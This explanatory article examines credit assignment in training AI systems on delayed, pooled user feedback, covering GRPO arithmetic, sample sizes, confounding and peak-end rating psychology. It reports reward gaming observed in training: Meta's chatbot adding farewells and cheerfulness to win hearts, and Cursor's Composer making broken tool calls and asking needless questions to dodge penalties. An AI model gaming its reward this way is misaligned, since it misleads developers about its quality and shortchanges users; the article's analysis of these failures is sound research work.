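# Credit assignment from delayed, aggregated user satisfaction when training AI systems

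## Why is it hard to tell which decision earned a user's approval?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each of many decisions contributed to their joint outcome. It arises whenever a learner acts many times before finding out how things went, as in chess, robotics, and training AI systems on user reactions. Developers of chatbots and coding assistants collect large numbers of these reactions, such as ratings, edits that users keep, and subscription renewals, and use them to adjust the model. A reaction usually follows several decisions, sometimes hundreds, and rarely comes with an explanation, so training has to spread a single verdict over all of them. This can make the model more likely to repeat a bad decision from a successful conversation, or less likely to repeat a good one from a failed conversation.

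Suppose a hair salon owner asks a coding assistant for a web page where customers can book appointments. The assistant first asks whether customers should pay when they book. In its second reply, it sets out a plan with a mistake that the owner has no reason to notice. The page will convert each appointment to universal time using the clock offset on the day the customer books, instead of the day of the appointment. The third reply is code that follows the plan, and the fourth is a friendly summary of what the page can do. The owner tries a few bookings for the same week, finds that they work, and gives a thumbs-up.

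Weeks later, the clocks go forward. An appointment booked in February for ten o'clock on an April morning now appears in the salon's calendar at eleven. Bookings collide, customers complain, and the owner cancels the subscription to the assistant without learning what went wrong.

A turn is one reply or action the model produces between two messages from the user. A session is the whole conversation or task, which technical papers call a trajectory or an episode. This session had four turns. The developer has only two pieces of feedback on it, a thumbs-up that day and a cancellation weeks later, and neither is specific to the plan.

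### How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning uses such facts to change a model. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that makes decisions in an environment and may receive a number (the reward) after each one. The program chooses its actions by a rule called the policy, and learning means searching for the policy that earns the most total reward on average. For a coding assistant, the policy is the language model itself, which gives every possible next reply a probability based on the conversation so far.

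In each training cycle, the model draws a reply from its probabilities, the reply receives a reward, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that replies followed by high reward become more likely in similar situations. This method is convenient because nobody needs to know what the right reply would have been, but the algorithm gets no information about why a reply earned its reward.

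A raw reward is a poor guide, because some requests please users whatever the model does. Algorithms therefore work with the advantage, which measures how much better things went than expected. In the standard notation, for an action *a* in a situation *s*,

$$A(s,a) = q(s,a) - v(s)$$

where *q* is the total reward to expect after taking that action and *v* is the total to expect from the situation before anyone knows which action the policy will take. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size of the number sets how hard the training pushes.

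In practice nobody knows *q*, so the simplest methods use the actual result instead. Suppose a thumbs-up counts as 1 and its absence as 0, and seven in ten sessions like the salon owner's end with a thumbs-up. Her session earned one, so it came out 0.3 better than expected. Under uniform credit, every turn in it receives an advantage of +0.3, including the flawed plan. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, calls this a crude approximation that works for shorter outputs. It becomes less informative as sessions grow. If a long task fails because of one wrong step at turn 3, the dozens of correct steps after it receive the same penalty.

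Most users never rate anything, so developers often add a reward model, a separate model trained on the available ratings or human judgments to predict how people would judge a new reply. Its predictions then serve as the reward. This approach became standard in 2022 and 2023, when, according to Zhang, the output being judged was typically a single answer of about 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A reward model can only learn what its raters could see. If salon owners approve plans with faulty date handling as often as sound ones, the reward model will predict equal approval for both.

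Reward hacking is a different failure, in which a policy scores well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. For example, an assistant's cheerful, confident summaries may raise its ratings whether or not the code works. The salon session involved no hacking, because the mistake in the plan was rewarded but did nothing to win the thumbs-up. The two failures do reinforce each other, though. When a reward cannot separate sound work from work that only looks sound, the policy can learn to make its work look better without making it better.

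### From seconds to months

A satisfaction signal is anything a developer takes as a sign that users are content. Common signals differ widely in when they arrive and how much they cover.

| Satisfaction signal | Usual delay | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting a suggested edit | Seconds | One suggestion |
| Thumbs or emoji reaction | Seconds to minutes | In name one reply, often the conversation so far |
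| A correction or a reworded request | Seconds to minutes | The last reply, or an older one whose fault has just surfaced |
| Rating at the end of a session | Minutes to hours | Every turn of the session |
| Code that the user keeps, rewrites or removes | Hours to weeks | The turns that shaped that code |
| Return visit | Days | Recent sessions, along with habit and need |
| Renewed or cancelled subscription | Weeks to months | Every session in the period, along with price and rival products |

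Quick signals attract developers because they are plentiful and come soon after the decision. The company behind the code editor Cursor, for example, trains on how users respond to its model. But these signals also come before most consequences appear. Retention, the share of users who stay, reflects more of those consequences, and some developers treat it as a goal in itself. However, by the time a user leaves, there may be hundreds of turns that could have contributed to that choice.

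Delay and aggregation are separate problems, though they often occur together. Feedback can be late but specific, like a bug report that arrives in April and identifies the faulty line of the plan, or prompt but aggregated, like a thumbs-up that comes ten seconds after the summary and covers four decisions.

### What gets added together

Most technical work addresses aggregation over turns, where one score covers a whole session. A user might give the same thumbs-up after four good replies, after three good replies and a bad one, or after a poor session whose charming last message won them over.

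A user's decision to keep or cancel a subscription also combines many sessions into one signal. If the salon owner used the assistant forty times before cancelling, the cancellation covers all forty sessions, though thirty-nine of them may have been excellent. To assign blame correctly, the developer would have to find the right session before looking for the right turn, and also allow for reasons unrelated to the model, such as the salon being short of money that month.

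Pooling ratings across users also hides disagreement among them. Suppose eight in ten users find a warning about untested date handling tiresome and rate the reply slightly lower, while the other two depend on the warning. A reward model trained on everyone's ratings will predict that warnings lower satisfaction. That is correct on average, but a policy that follows it will drop the warning even for the users who need it, unless the model can tell from the conversation which kind of user it has.

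A reward that combines several goals can also hide which of them was met. A developer might give 60% of the weight to the user's rating, 30% to whether the code passes automatic tests and 10% to brevity. A short session with a delighted user and failing tests then scores 0.7, and so does a short session with a half-satisfied user and passing tests. The training algorithm receives only the total, so it cannot tell these sessions apart. The weights also fix in advance how much user satisfaction makes up for a failed test. The developer can recover the lost information by keeping the three separate scores, but this isn't possible for a single thumbs-up over four turns, because the user never rated the turns separately.

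### Credit is a comparison

Credit for a thumbs-up has to reflect how much each turn mattered, and a turn can be part of a successful conversation without affecting the result. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that makes a series of two-way choices, where the first choice alone determines whether it will reach the reward. Every later choice in a successful run is "optimal" in the sense that the run still succeeds, but swapping any of them for the other option would have changed nothing.

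So the credit of a decision is the difference it made to the outcome, compared with a stated alternative decision in the same situation:

$$\text{credit} = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a']$$

Here *R* is the outcome, *a* is what the model did and *a′* is the alternative. The advantage is the special case in which the alternative is whatever the policy would ordinarily do at that point. Zhang insists on stating the alternative, how the session continues afterwards, how far ahead one looks, and who or what scores the result. Changing any of these changes the quantity. Some invented numbers for the salon show how much the choice matters.

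| Decision | Alternative | Effect on the chance of a thumbs-up | Effect on the chance of still subscribing in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Start planning at once | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Flawed plan | Same plan with sound date handling | 0 | −0.40 |
| Friendly summary | Plain summary | +0.10 | 0 |
| Friendly summary | Summary that warns of untested date handling | +0.05 | −0.25 |

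The plan gets no credit for the thumbs-up but a lot of blame for the cancellation. The friendly summary is harmless compared with a plain one and harmful compared with one that includes a warning, even though its text is the same in both rows. We can't say how good the summary was without specifying what else the assistant might have written and which outcome counts.

Researchers have not settled on one measure of credit. Pignatelli and colleagues list nine in common use. They write that the measures that best capture cause and effect are the hardest to learn from experience, while those that capture only correlation are easier to learn but more likely to fail when circumstances change.

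A deeper difficulty is that nobody observes how the user would have reacted to the alternative. The salon owner saw only one plan. More data of the same kind may not help, as a proof by Zhang shows when restated for an assistant. Suppose the assistant asks half its users a clarifying question, its choice depends on some circumstance missing from the logs, and every user gives a thumbs-up. In one world, the users who got a question would have been unhappy without it and the rest would have been happy either way, so asking raises approval by half on average. In another, the users who got a question would have been happy either way and the rest would have resented one, so asking lowers approval by half. The logs are identical in both worlds, so no method that uses only the text, the action and the rating can determine whether asking deserves positive or negative credit, however many sessions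 are logged. To find out, a developer must either return to the same situation and try the alternative, or make assumptions about why the assistant chose as it did.

### An old problem

In 1961, Marvin Minsky asked how to divide credit for a won game among the decisions that led to it. Each success, he wrote in a passage quoted by Pignatelli and colleagues, "is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". He considered giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit, but thought this would work only if the decisions were largely independent. As a warning, he cited a machine that tried to learn to write 64-instruction programs by strengthening every instruction in any program that worked, and took about a thousand times longer than pure chance.

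Richard Sutton's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), addressed this problem, and his paper *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988) analysed a partial answer. Its example is a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. He can wait until Saturday and correct the whole week's predictions at once. Or, if his forecast rises from 50% on Monday to 75% on Tuesday, he can use that change to raise his estimate for days like Monday immediately. *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), the Cambridge thesis of Chris Watkins, added Q-learning, which estimates the later reward to expect from each action in each situation. Sutton's method depends on evidence arriving before the final outcome. The salon saw no sign of trouble between the flawed plan and the change of the clocks, so there was no change in forecast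 to learn from.

### Longer work, later verdicts

Models have recently started doing more work before anyone judges it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks this with the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that length doubled every four months in METR's original plot. An update in November added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who wrote that update, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

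A model's time horizon indicates how many choices it now makes between one human check and the next. It doesn't directly measure how long the user waits, because it counts human hours and the model may need far fewer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's own researchers, who are much heavier users than most people. Between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents completed without help rose from 13% to 35%, among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A Russian trade-press account of the same report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that by mid-October more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. Someone running that many agents is unlikely to read each plan before the code arrives.

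Developers can do without the user's verdict when a computer can check the result. According to Newsroom America, such checks are why reinforcement learning has made its large gains in mathematics and coding, and it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. User satisfaction is often both. Sessions are also long. Zhang puts agent tasks at 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one software-engineering set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the salon owner's assistant had worked that way, the flawed plan would have been one decision among about 64, and the owner would still have given a single thumbs-up.

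## How does a late rating get credited to the wrong decision?

Under uniform credit, that thumbs-up would count equally for all 64 decisions, the flawed plan included. A common way to compute the credit is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a 2024 algorithm in which the model attempts the same task several times and training compares the results. *STEP* (2025) gives the version for long sessions:

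$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}$$

Here *R*ᵢ is the score of session *i*, and *N* is the number of sessions in the group. Every turn in session *i* receives the same advantage, *A*ᵢ.

### Good turns in bad sessions

Suppose a model builds the salon's booking page four times, and testers rate the sessions 5, 4, 2 and 1 on the same day. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.58.

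| Rating | Date handling in the plan | Advantage of every turn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Flawed | +1.26 |
| 4 | Sound | +0.63 |
| 2 | Flawed | −0.63 |
| 1 | Sound | −1.26 |

The two flawed plans receive +0.63 in total and the two sound plans receive −0.63, so training on this group of sessions makes the flawed plan more likely. Date handling had no influence on the ratings. The lowest-rated session happened to combine a sound plan with a page that wouldn't load, and the plan received the same penalty as the broken code.

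Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the size of a penalty depend on the other sessions in the group. In a group rated 5, 5, 5 and 4, the session rated 4 gets an advantage of −1.73, a larger penalty than the session rated 1 got above. If all four ratings are the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Failed sessions contain plenty of sound work. *InT* (2026) located the first mistake in failed attempts at reasoning problems and found that it often came after many correct steps. Failed attempts also tend to be longer than successful ones, by 10,000 to 15,000 tokens in earlier work that the paper cites, so the penalty for failure covers a lot of correct text.

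*TAPO* (2026) defines "credit misassignment" as penalizing a step in a failed run that could have led to success as heavily as one that could not. Uniform credit does this in a single failed run. It can still work because the errors can cancel over many runs. A useful step appears more often in successful runs than in failed ones, so it receives more reward than punishment overall.

But the cancelling can fail. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) followed a small language model as it learned to solve math problems using a tool. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a comparison model that used no tools. The model still called the tool about as often as before, but fewer of the calls ran successfully.

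The paper traces this to arithmetic. The model tends to retry when a tool call fails, so failed sessions contain more calls. Suppose three successful sessions have four turns and one 40-token call each, while one failed session has eight turns and six such calls. The paper's variant of GRPO weights each session by its number of turns, which gives the successes an advantage of +0.82 and the failure −1.22. The successes contribute 120 tool tokens at +0.82 and the failure contributes 240 at −1.22, for a total of about −200, so the net effect is to discourage tool calls even though three of the four sessions succeeded.

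A second effect made this worse. Training averaged over tokens, so long sessions, which were mostly failures, counted for more than short ones. This weighting alone turned the overall credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of training batches. The paper's remedy, which combines a correction for the negative credit with two other changes, raised average accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on a model of the same size. This is consistent with the diagnosis. The same arithmetic would apply to anything an assistant does mainly when a session is already going badly, such as apologising or running extra tests.

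Clarifying questions can also get the wrong credit. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) trained a shopping assistant with a simulated customer who refers to "that jacket" in a room with many jackets. The assistant may ask up to three questions, each of which lowers its reward by 0.1, before it names an item for +1 or −1. Under GRPO, a useful question and a redundant one in the same session get the same advantage. In one of five training runs, the assistant stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 sessions, and by the end it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or more. This didn't happen in the other four runs. Another method, which estimates the value of each turn separately, also tended to produce assistants that asked one question too few, so uniform credit can't be the whole explanation.

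Even with finer-grained credit, a correct decision can be rewarded or penalized depending on the rest of the session. *AdaStep* (2026) describes two successful shopping sessions in which an agent chose the correct pack size. The agent finished one in 8 steps, but in the other it went back to the search results and took 23. GiGPO, which adds a step-level correction to GRPO, gave the correct choice an advantage of +3.33 in the short session and −1.51 in the long one.

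### How many sessions it takes to notice one decision

If errors cancel only over many sessions, a developer needs to know how many. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gave drug researchers a rule that they could memorise. To compare two groups, each needs about

$$n = \frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

members, where *d* is the difference to detect and *s*² is the variance of the outcome. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none.

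Now compare sessions in which the assistant asked a clarifying question with sessions in which it didn't. Suppose the question adds *d* to the session's score, and each of the session's *T* turns adds its own independent variation with variance *s*². Independent variances add up, so the whole score has variance *Ts*² and the rule becomes

$$n = \frac{16\,T s^2}{d^2}$$

With *s* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, the requirement grows like this:

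| Turns in the session | Sessions needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64 |
| 4 | 256 |
| 25 | 1,600 |
| 64 | 4,096 |

If a decision has half the effect, detecting it takes four times as many sessions, or 6,400 per group at 25 turns. This number is the same whether users add up their impressions or average them, because averaging shrinks the effect and the noise in the same proportion.

Assuming independence is optimistic, because a user having a bad day may judge every reply more harshly, and then the variations offset each other less. If every pair of turns in a 25-turn session has a correlation of just 0.1, the requirement rises from 1,600 to 5,440.

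Training is more complicated than comparing two groups, but the noise grows in the same way. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse than with one turn. Models trained this way can drift into repeating themselves, because the signal is too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives an example from a commercial coding model. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake hardly changes the final reward.

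More data doesn't help when users tend to react at a particular moment and training credits whatever the model said just then. Dilution alone would only slow large companies down, because they can collect thousands of sessions.

### The goodbye that earned a heart

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which the company calls a Love Reaction. About 0.1% of replies get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these hearts to train the chatbot's underlying model and tested the results on the public.

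The researchers chose hearts partly because users who give them tend to come back. They compared the share of hearts on a user's first day with whether that user was active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for how much the user had used the chatbot on the first day. A share of hearts 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. The same difference was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

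These are correlations, and people who already like a product are likely to both give hearts and return. They also involve much larger differences than training could produce. If the share means hearts per reply, a rise from 0.1% to 0.128% would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%, even if giving hearts caused people to return.

The team next trained a reward model on a million replies, each labelled 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if not. They raised the share of hearted replies in this data to 10%. The reward model's input included up to ten turns of earlier conversation, but the label applied to the last reply. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live use. But it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals.

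Training then combined this reward model with two others, for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3). The researchers made three versions that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts and randomly assigned users to them, with at least a million prompts per version.

| Version | Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
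|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The larger gain is well supported, but the smaller one is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval for the lift of under 1% to nearly 19%. By Lehr's rule, reliably detecting a 9.7% lift in a reaction this rare would take about 1.8 million prompts per version. The paper's calculation also treats every prompt as independent, though one person may send many, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

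The farewells arose because users often gave a heart as they closed a conversation, so the label was attached to the chatbot's last reply. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart. A user might have been grateful for advice given six turns earlier, but the reward model learned to associate hearts with farewells, and the chatbot learned to produce farewells. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

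The extra goodbyes did little to raise even the rate of hearts. Per 100,000 replies, the aggressive version received about 28 extra hearts and produced about 2,080 extra replies containing "bye". If each of those replies had twice the usual chance of a heart, they would account for only about two of the 28. Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues found by reading samples and using an automatic classifier. The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

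The researchers acknowledge that a reaction at the end of a long conversation may belong to the last reply or to something earlier. To see how much this matters, they took a public set of paired answers in which annotators had marked the better one, kept one answer from each pair, and trained a reward model on the separated answers. It was only 3% less accurate than a model trained on the intact pairs. This suggests that losing the comparisons does little harm, but it doesn't test the effect of timing. The annotators were judging the final answer, so the label always applied to that answer, whereas a heart at the end of a chat may be thanks for something else.

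*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined two large collections of chatbot conversations and found that users' later messages often contained complaints, while praise was rare. Feedback was concentrated towards the end of conversations in one collection and spread more evenly in the other. A developer who credits each reaction to the reply just before it would therefore mostly reward farewells on one service and mostly penalize late replies on another.

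### Failures that leave no feedback

Meta counted a reply without a heart as a zero, whether the user was annoyed or satisfied but busy. A developer can instead drop cases that have no usable feedback, but this creates a different problem. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how that problem affected Composer, the coding model in the Cursor editor.

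Cursor deploys a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens of user interactions, and converts users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model, runs automatic tests for regressions, and releases the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day. This speed keeps the feedback relevant because it comes from the same model, or nearly the same one, that Cursor is about to adjust. Even so, Jackson and colleagues call the training objective noisy and say that progress requires large batches of data.

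In a live comparison, this training increased the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in users' code by 2.28%. It also reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and waiting time by 10.3%. The post gives no margins of error. It reports that most feedback arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. That is enough time to find code that won't run, but far too little to find a fault that appears only when the clocks change.

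The first problem was that Composer began to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, so a broken call never led to a negative reward.

Suppose a success counts as +1, a failure as −1 and a discarded example as 0. An honest attempt with a 20% chance of success is worth −0.6 on average, so a broken call, which gets discarded, scores higher. Broken calls can become more common even if training never rewards them. As training makes honest attempts at hard tasks less likely, other outputs become more likely, and a broken call is one of the few that training never penalizes. Cursor solved this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

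An experiment on coding problems shows the same effect under more controlled conditions. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied how often training ignored answers that hit the length limit. The more of these answers training ignored, the faster the model's answers grew and the closer they came to the limit. Ignoring only 30% of the eligible answers produced growth about as fast as ignoring all of them. The researchers wanted longer answers, so a moderate effect was useful to them, but ignoring every cut-off answer led to a rapid drop in performance after early gains.

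Composer's other workaround was harder to spot. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by making no edit. Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A question is often the right response to an ambiguous request, but here asking one was better for Composer's reward whenever an edit seemed likely to fail, and the reward did nothing to discourage repeated questions. The editing rate fell steeply until the company noticed and changed the reward.

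Credit for a question should include both the better edit it makes possible and the time it takes from the user. Cursor's reward at first counted neither, so the model asked too many questions. In the jacket experiment, the reward included both, but the method spread the total evenly over the session, and in one run the model asked too few questions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, since every attempt becomes a kind of bug report. This is true of faults that users notice or the company measures. Monitoring the editing rate exposed the surplus of questions. No comparable statistic would have revealed the fault in the salon's date handling, because the owner kept the code and had no complaint until spring.

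The company expects future feedback to be rarer but clearer, because people will judge finished work after several hours instead of single edits. A rating of finished work covers more consequences, but it also covers more decisions. By the calculation above, if a session has four times as many turns, it takes four times as many ratings to reveal the effect of any one turn.

### Causes outside the logs

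Even immediate feedback on every session can mislead when an unrecorded factor affects both the model's choice and the user's reaction. Zhang describes two worlds that depend on a hidden coin flip, where the logs aren't enough to tell whether a clarifying question helped or hurt. The assistant asks a question on heads and doesn't on tails, and every session earns a reward of 1.

| Hidden coin | What the assistant did | Reward observed | Reward for the opposite choice, world A | Reward for the opposite choice, world B |
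|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Asked | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | Didn't ask | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On average, asking is worth +1/2 in world A and −1/2 in world B, but the worlds differ only in the last two columns, which nobody observes.

The user's mood can have the same effect as the coin. Suppose an assistant jokes with cheerful users and stays formal with everyone else, and all of them are satisfied. The cheerful users might have found formality cold, or they might have been happy with anything, while jokes would have irritated the others. A developer who reads only the replies and the ratings can't tell which is true, or whether to encourage joking.

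Task difficulty can reverse the apparent effect of a good habit even when the assistant doesn't follow a strict rule. Suppose it runs extra tests on most hard tasks and few easy ones, with these invented results:

| Tasks | Approval with extra tests | Approval without extra tests |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% of 200 sessions | 90% of 800 sessions |
| Hard | 55% of 800 sessions | 40% of 200 sessions |
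| All | 63% of 1,000 sessions | 80% of 1,000 sessions |

Testing raises approval on both easy and hard tasks, but it seems to lower approval by 17 points when the tasks are pooled, because the assistant mostly tests when the work is difficult. In this example, a developer who recorded difficulty could correct the mistake by comparing tasks of similar difficulty. GRPO makes a like comparison automatically in simulated training, since every attempt in a group starts from the same task. Real users usually make a request only once, so their ratings have to be compared with those of other people with other tasks.

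Ratings seem to depend on things that a transcript leaves out. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant that guides people through recipes and do-it-yourself jobs. Users who started a task gave an average rating of 3.84, against 3.05 for those who didn't, and users who finished one gave 4.17. The assistant may have earned those higher ratings, or people who arrived with time and patience may have been more likely both to finish and to rate generously. None of 39 measured features correlated strongly with the ratings. Outside annotators agreed fairly well with one another (0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but much less with the users (0.22).

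Zhang's example applies only when the assistant's choice depends on something missing from the logs. A language model chooses its reply from its input text and some random sampling. If a developer stores everything the model saw, two different replies to the same input differ only by chance, so the user's unspoken mood can't have influenced which one the model gave. The problem can still arise when the logs omit files or earlier conversations that the model had read, or when they mix versions of the model that served different kinds of users.

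Even with complete logs, long conversations almost never repeat word for word. To learn from them, a reward model has to treat different conversations as similar, and it may group hard tasks with easy ones. A developer can avoid this problem by randomly choosing, in a set of comparable sessions, whether the assistant asks its question. Users' moods and the difficulty of their tasks then even out between the two groups. By Lehr's rule, detecting a rise in the thumbs-up rate from 70% to 75% would take about 1,300 sessions in each group, and the result would apply only to that one decision.

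## What does a satisfaction rating measure?

Random assignment can show whether a clarifying question raises ratings, but whether higher ratings mean users are better off depends partly on how people turn an experience into a rating. Some credit assignment methods use return decomposition, which splits a session's score into scores for each turn that add up to the total. This makes most sense if a rating is a kind of sum, which every good turn raises and every bad turn lowers. Psychologists tested that idea on pain in the 1990s and found that people's overall judgments don't work this way.

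### Choosing the longer ordeal

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, the other hand also spent 60 seconds at 14°C, then 30 more seconds while the water slowly warmed to about 15°C, which most students still found unpleasant. The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one, even though it involved more discomfort in total.

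During each trial, the students reported their discomfort on a dial that ran from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the readings averaged 8.4 in one trial and 8.3 in the other. In the long trial's extra 30 seconds they fell by 2.65 on average, though some students noticed little change. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. The 11 whose discomfort fell by less split almost evenly, so the preference seems to have come from the milder ending. On average the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but this had little to do with their choice.

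According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. Duration neglect means that the experience's length hardly affects their judgment. Redelmeier and Kahneman found both patterns in 154 patients who reported their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but their length had no significant effect on patients' ratings of how bad the experience had been, either immediately afterwards or a month later.

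These patients' procedures differed in many ways, so a randomized trial gives better evidence about the effect of endings. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary procedure or one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument at rest for up to three minutes before removing it. This made the last minutes less painful (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10). Patients with the milder ending rated the whole procedure's discomfort 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 in the other group.

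The milder ending also lowered the average pain slightly, by 0.2 points. Judging by how closely ratings followed average pain across all the patients, that would explain only about 0.15 of the half-point difference, so the ending probably had an effect of its own, although the estimate is rough.

The milder ending had a less certain effect on behaviour than on memory. Over about five years, 53% of the patients who had it came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the rest. Chance could easily produce that difference, which became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical histories and findings. A developer who improves the end of a session may likewise get a better rating without keeping more users.

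### How the rule has held up

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from this line of research. Peaks and endings together correlated at 0.58 with people's overall judgments (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). They predicted those judgments better than the beginning, the least intense moment or the general trend. Duration had essentially no effect. However, a plain average of all the moments predicted the judgments about as well as the peak and the end. In the colonoscopy trial, the average did better. Remembered discomfort correlated at 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with the worst moment and 0.33 with the last three minutes.

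The rule also has limits. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* acknowledges that duration might matter when an experience is far longer or shorter than people expect, as when an assistant spends an hour on a one-minute job. According to research discussed in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, the influence of peaks and endings weakens between three and seven weeks after the event. The best predictor of how people judge an ordinary day is the average of their feelings, weighted by how long each lasted, and they largely ignore how the day ended. Scharbert and colleagues (2025), in the *European Journal of Personality*, report that the effects also differ between global questions and more specific ones.

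Most sessions with an assistant are more like an ordinary day than a colonoscopy, so a developer can't assume that the peak-end rule describes every rating. It plausibly describes some, such as those that follow an infuriating failure.

### Why turn scores may not add up

Suppose an assistant fails a user badly twice, and each failure feels like a −4. It then sends a mildly irritating apology that feels like a −1. The table compares three ways the user might arrive at a rating. "Peak-end" is the average of the worst turn and the last one.

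| How the turns felt | Sum | Average | Peak-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4, −4 | −8 | −4 | −4 |
| −4, −4, −1 | −9 | −3 | −2.5 |
| 0, −4, −1 (first failure repaired) | −5 | −1.7 | −2.5 |
| 0, 0, −1 (both failures repaired) | −1 | −0.3 | −1 |

The apology lowers the sum from −8 to −9 but raises both the average and the peak-end score. So an unpleasant extra turn can raise a rating even if the user averages the turns instead of following the peak-end rule.

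Whether users average over turns or follow the peak-end rule affects how credit can be divided. If they average, a developer can multiply the rating by the number of turns to recover the sum (−3 × 3 = −9), so methods that rely on addition still work. No such conversion exists for a peak-end rating. Fixing either failure alone doesn't change the rating, because the other is just as bad, but fixing both raises it by 1.5. If the rating were a sum of separate turn scores, fixing both would raise it by the sum of the two separate gains, which is zero.

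Return decomposition would still split the rating into three parts, since any number can be split that way, but the developer couldn't use them to work out what would have happened if the assistant had acted differently at each turn. Training on these ratings would also create a poor incentive, because an assistant that has already failed twice gains 1.5 points by adding the apology but would have gained nothing by avoiding one of the failures.

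### The last turn and the worst turn

Studies of web search come closer to the use of an AI assistant, because people often need several queries to finish a task. *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2019) found, in a laboratory study with complex search tasks, that satisfaction with the whole session correlated most strongly with satisfaction with the last query. Older measures of search quality had given later queries less weight, on the theory that users' attention fades. *Cascade or Recency* (2020) introduced measures that also weight queries by recency, and these matched users' satisfaction better. The strength of the recency effect varied greatly with the difficulty and complexity of the task.

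These correlations don't prove that memory favours endings. *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation* (2024) points out that a user whose first few queries succeed may not need any more. The last query is often the one that worked, so a user who rates the session by its result could seem to be rating its ending. Earlier queries may also deserve some credit if they taught the user which words to search for.

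*Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) studied 3,129 conversations with Amazon's Alexa. Experts rated each of the 20,167 turns from 1 to 5, and users rated each whole conversation on a similar scale. The researchers trained a model to predict the users' ratings and learn how much weight to give each turn. An earlier framework, PARADISE, learned only from ratings of whole dialogues.

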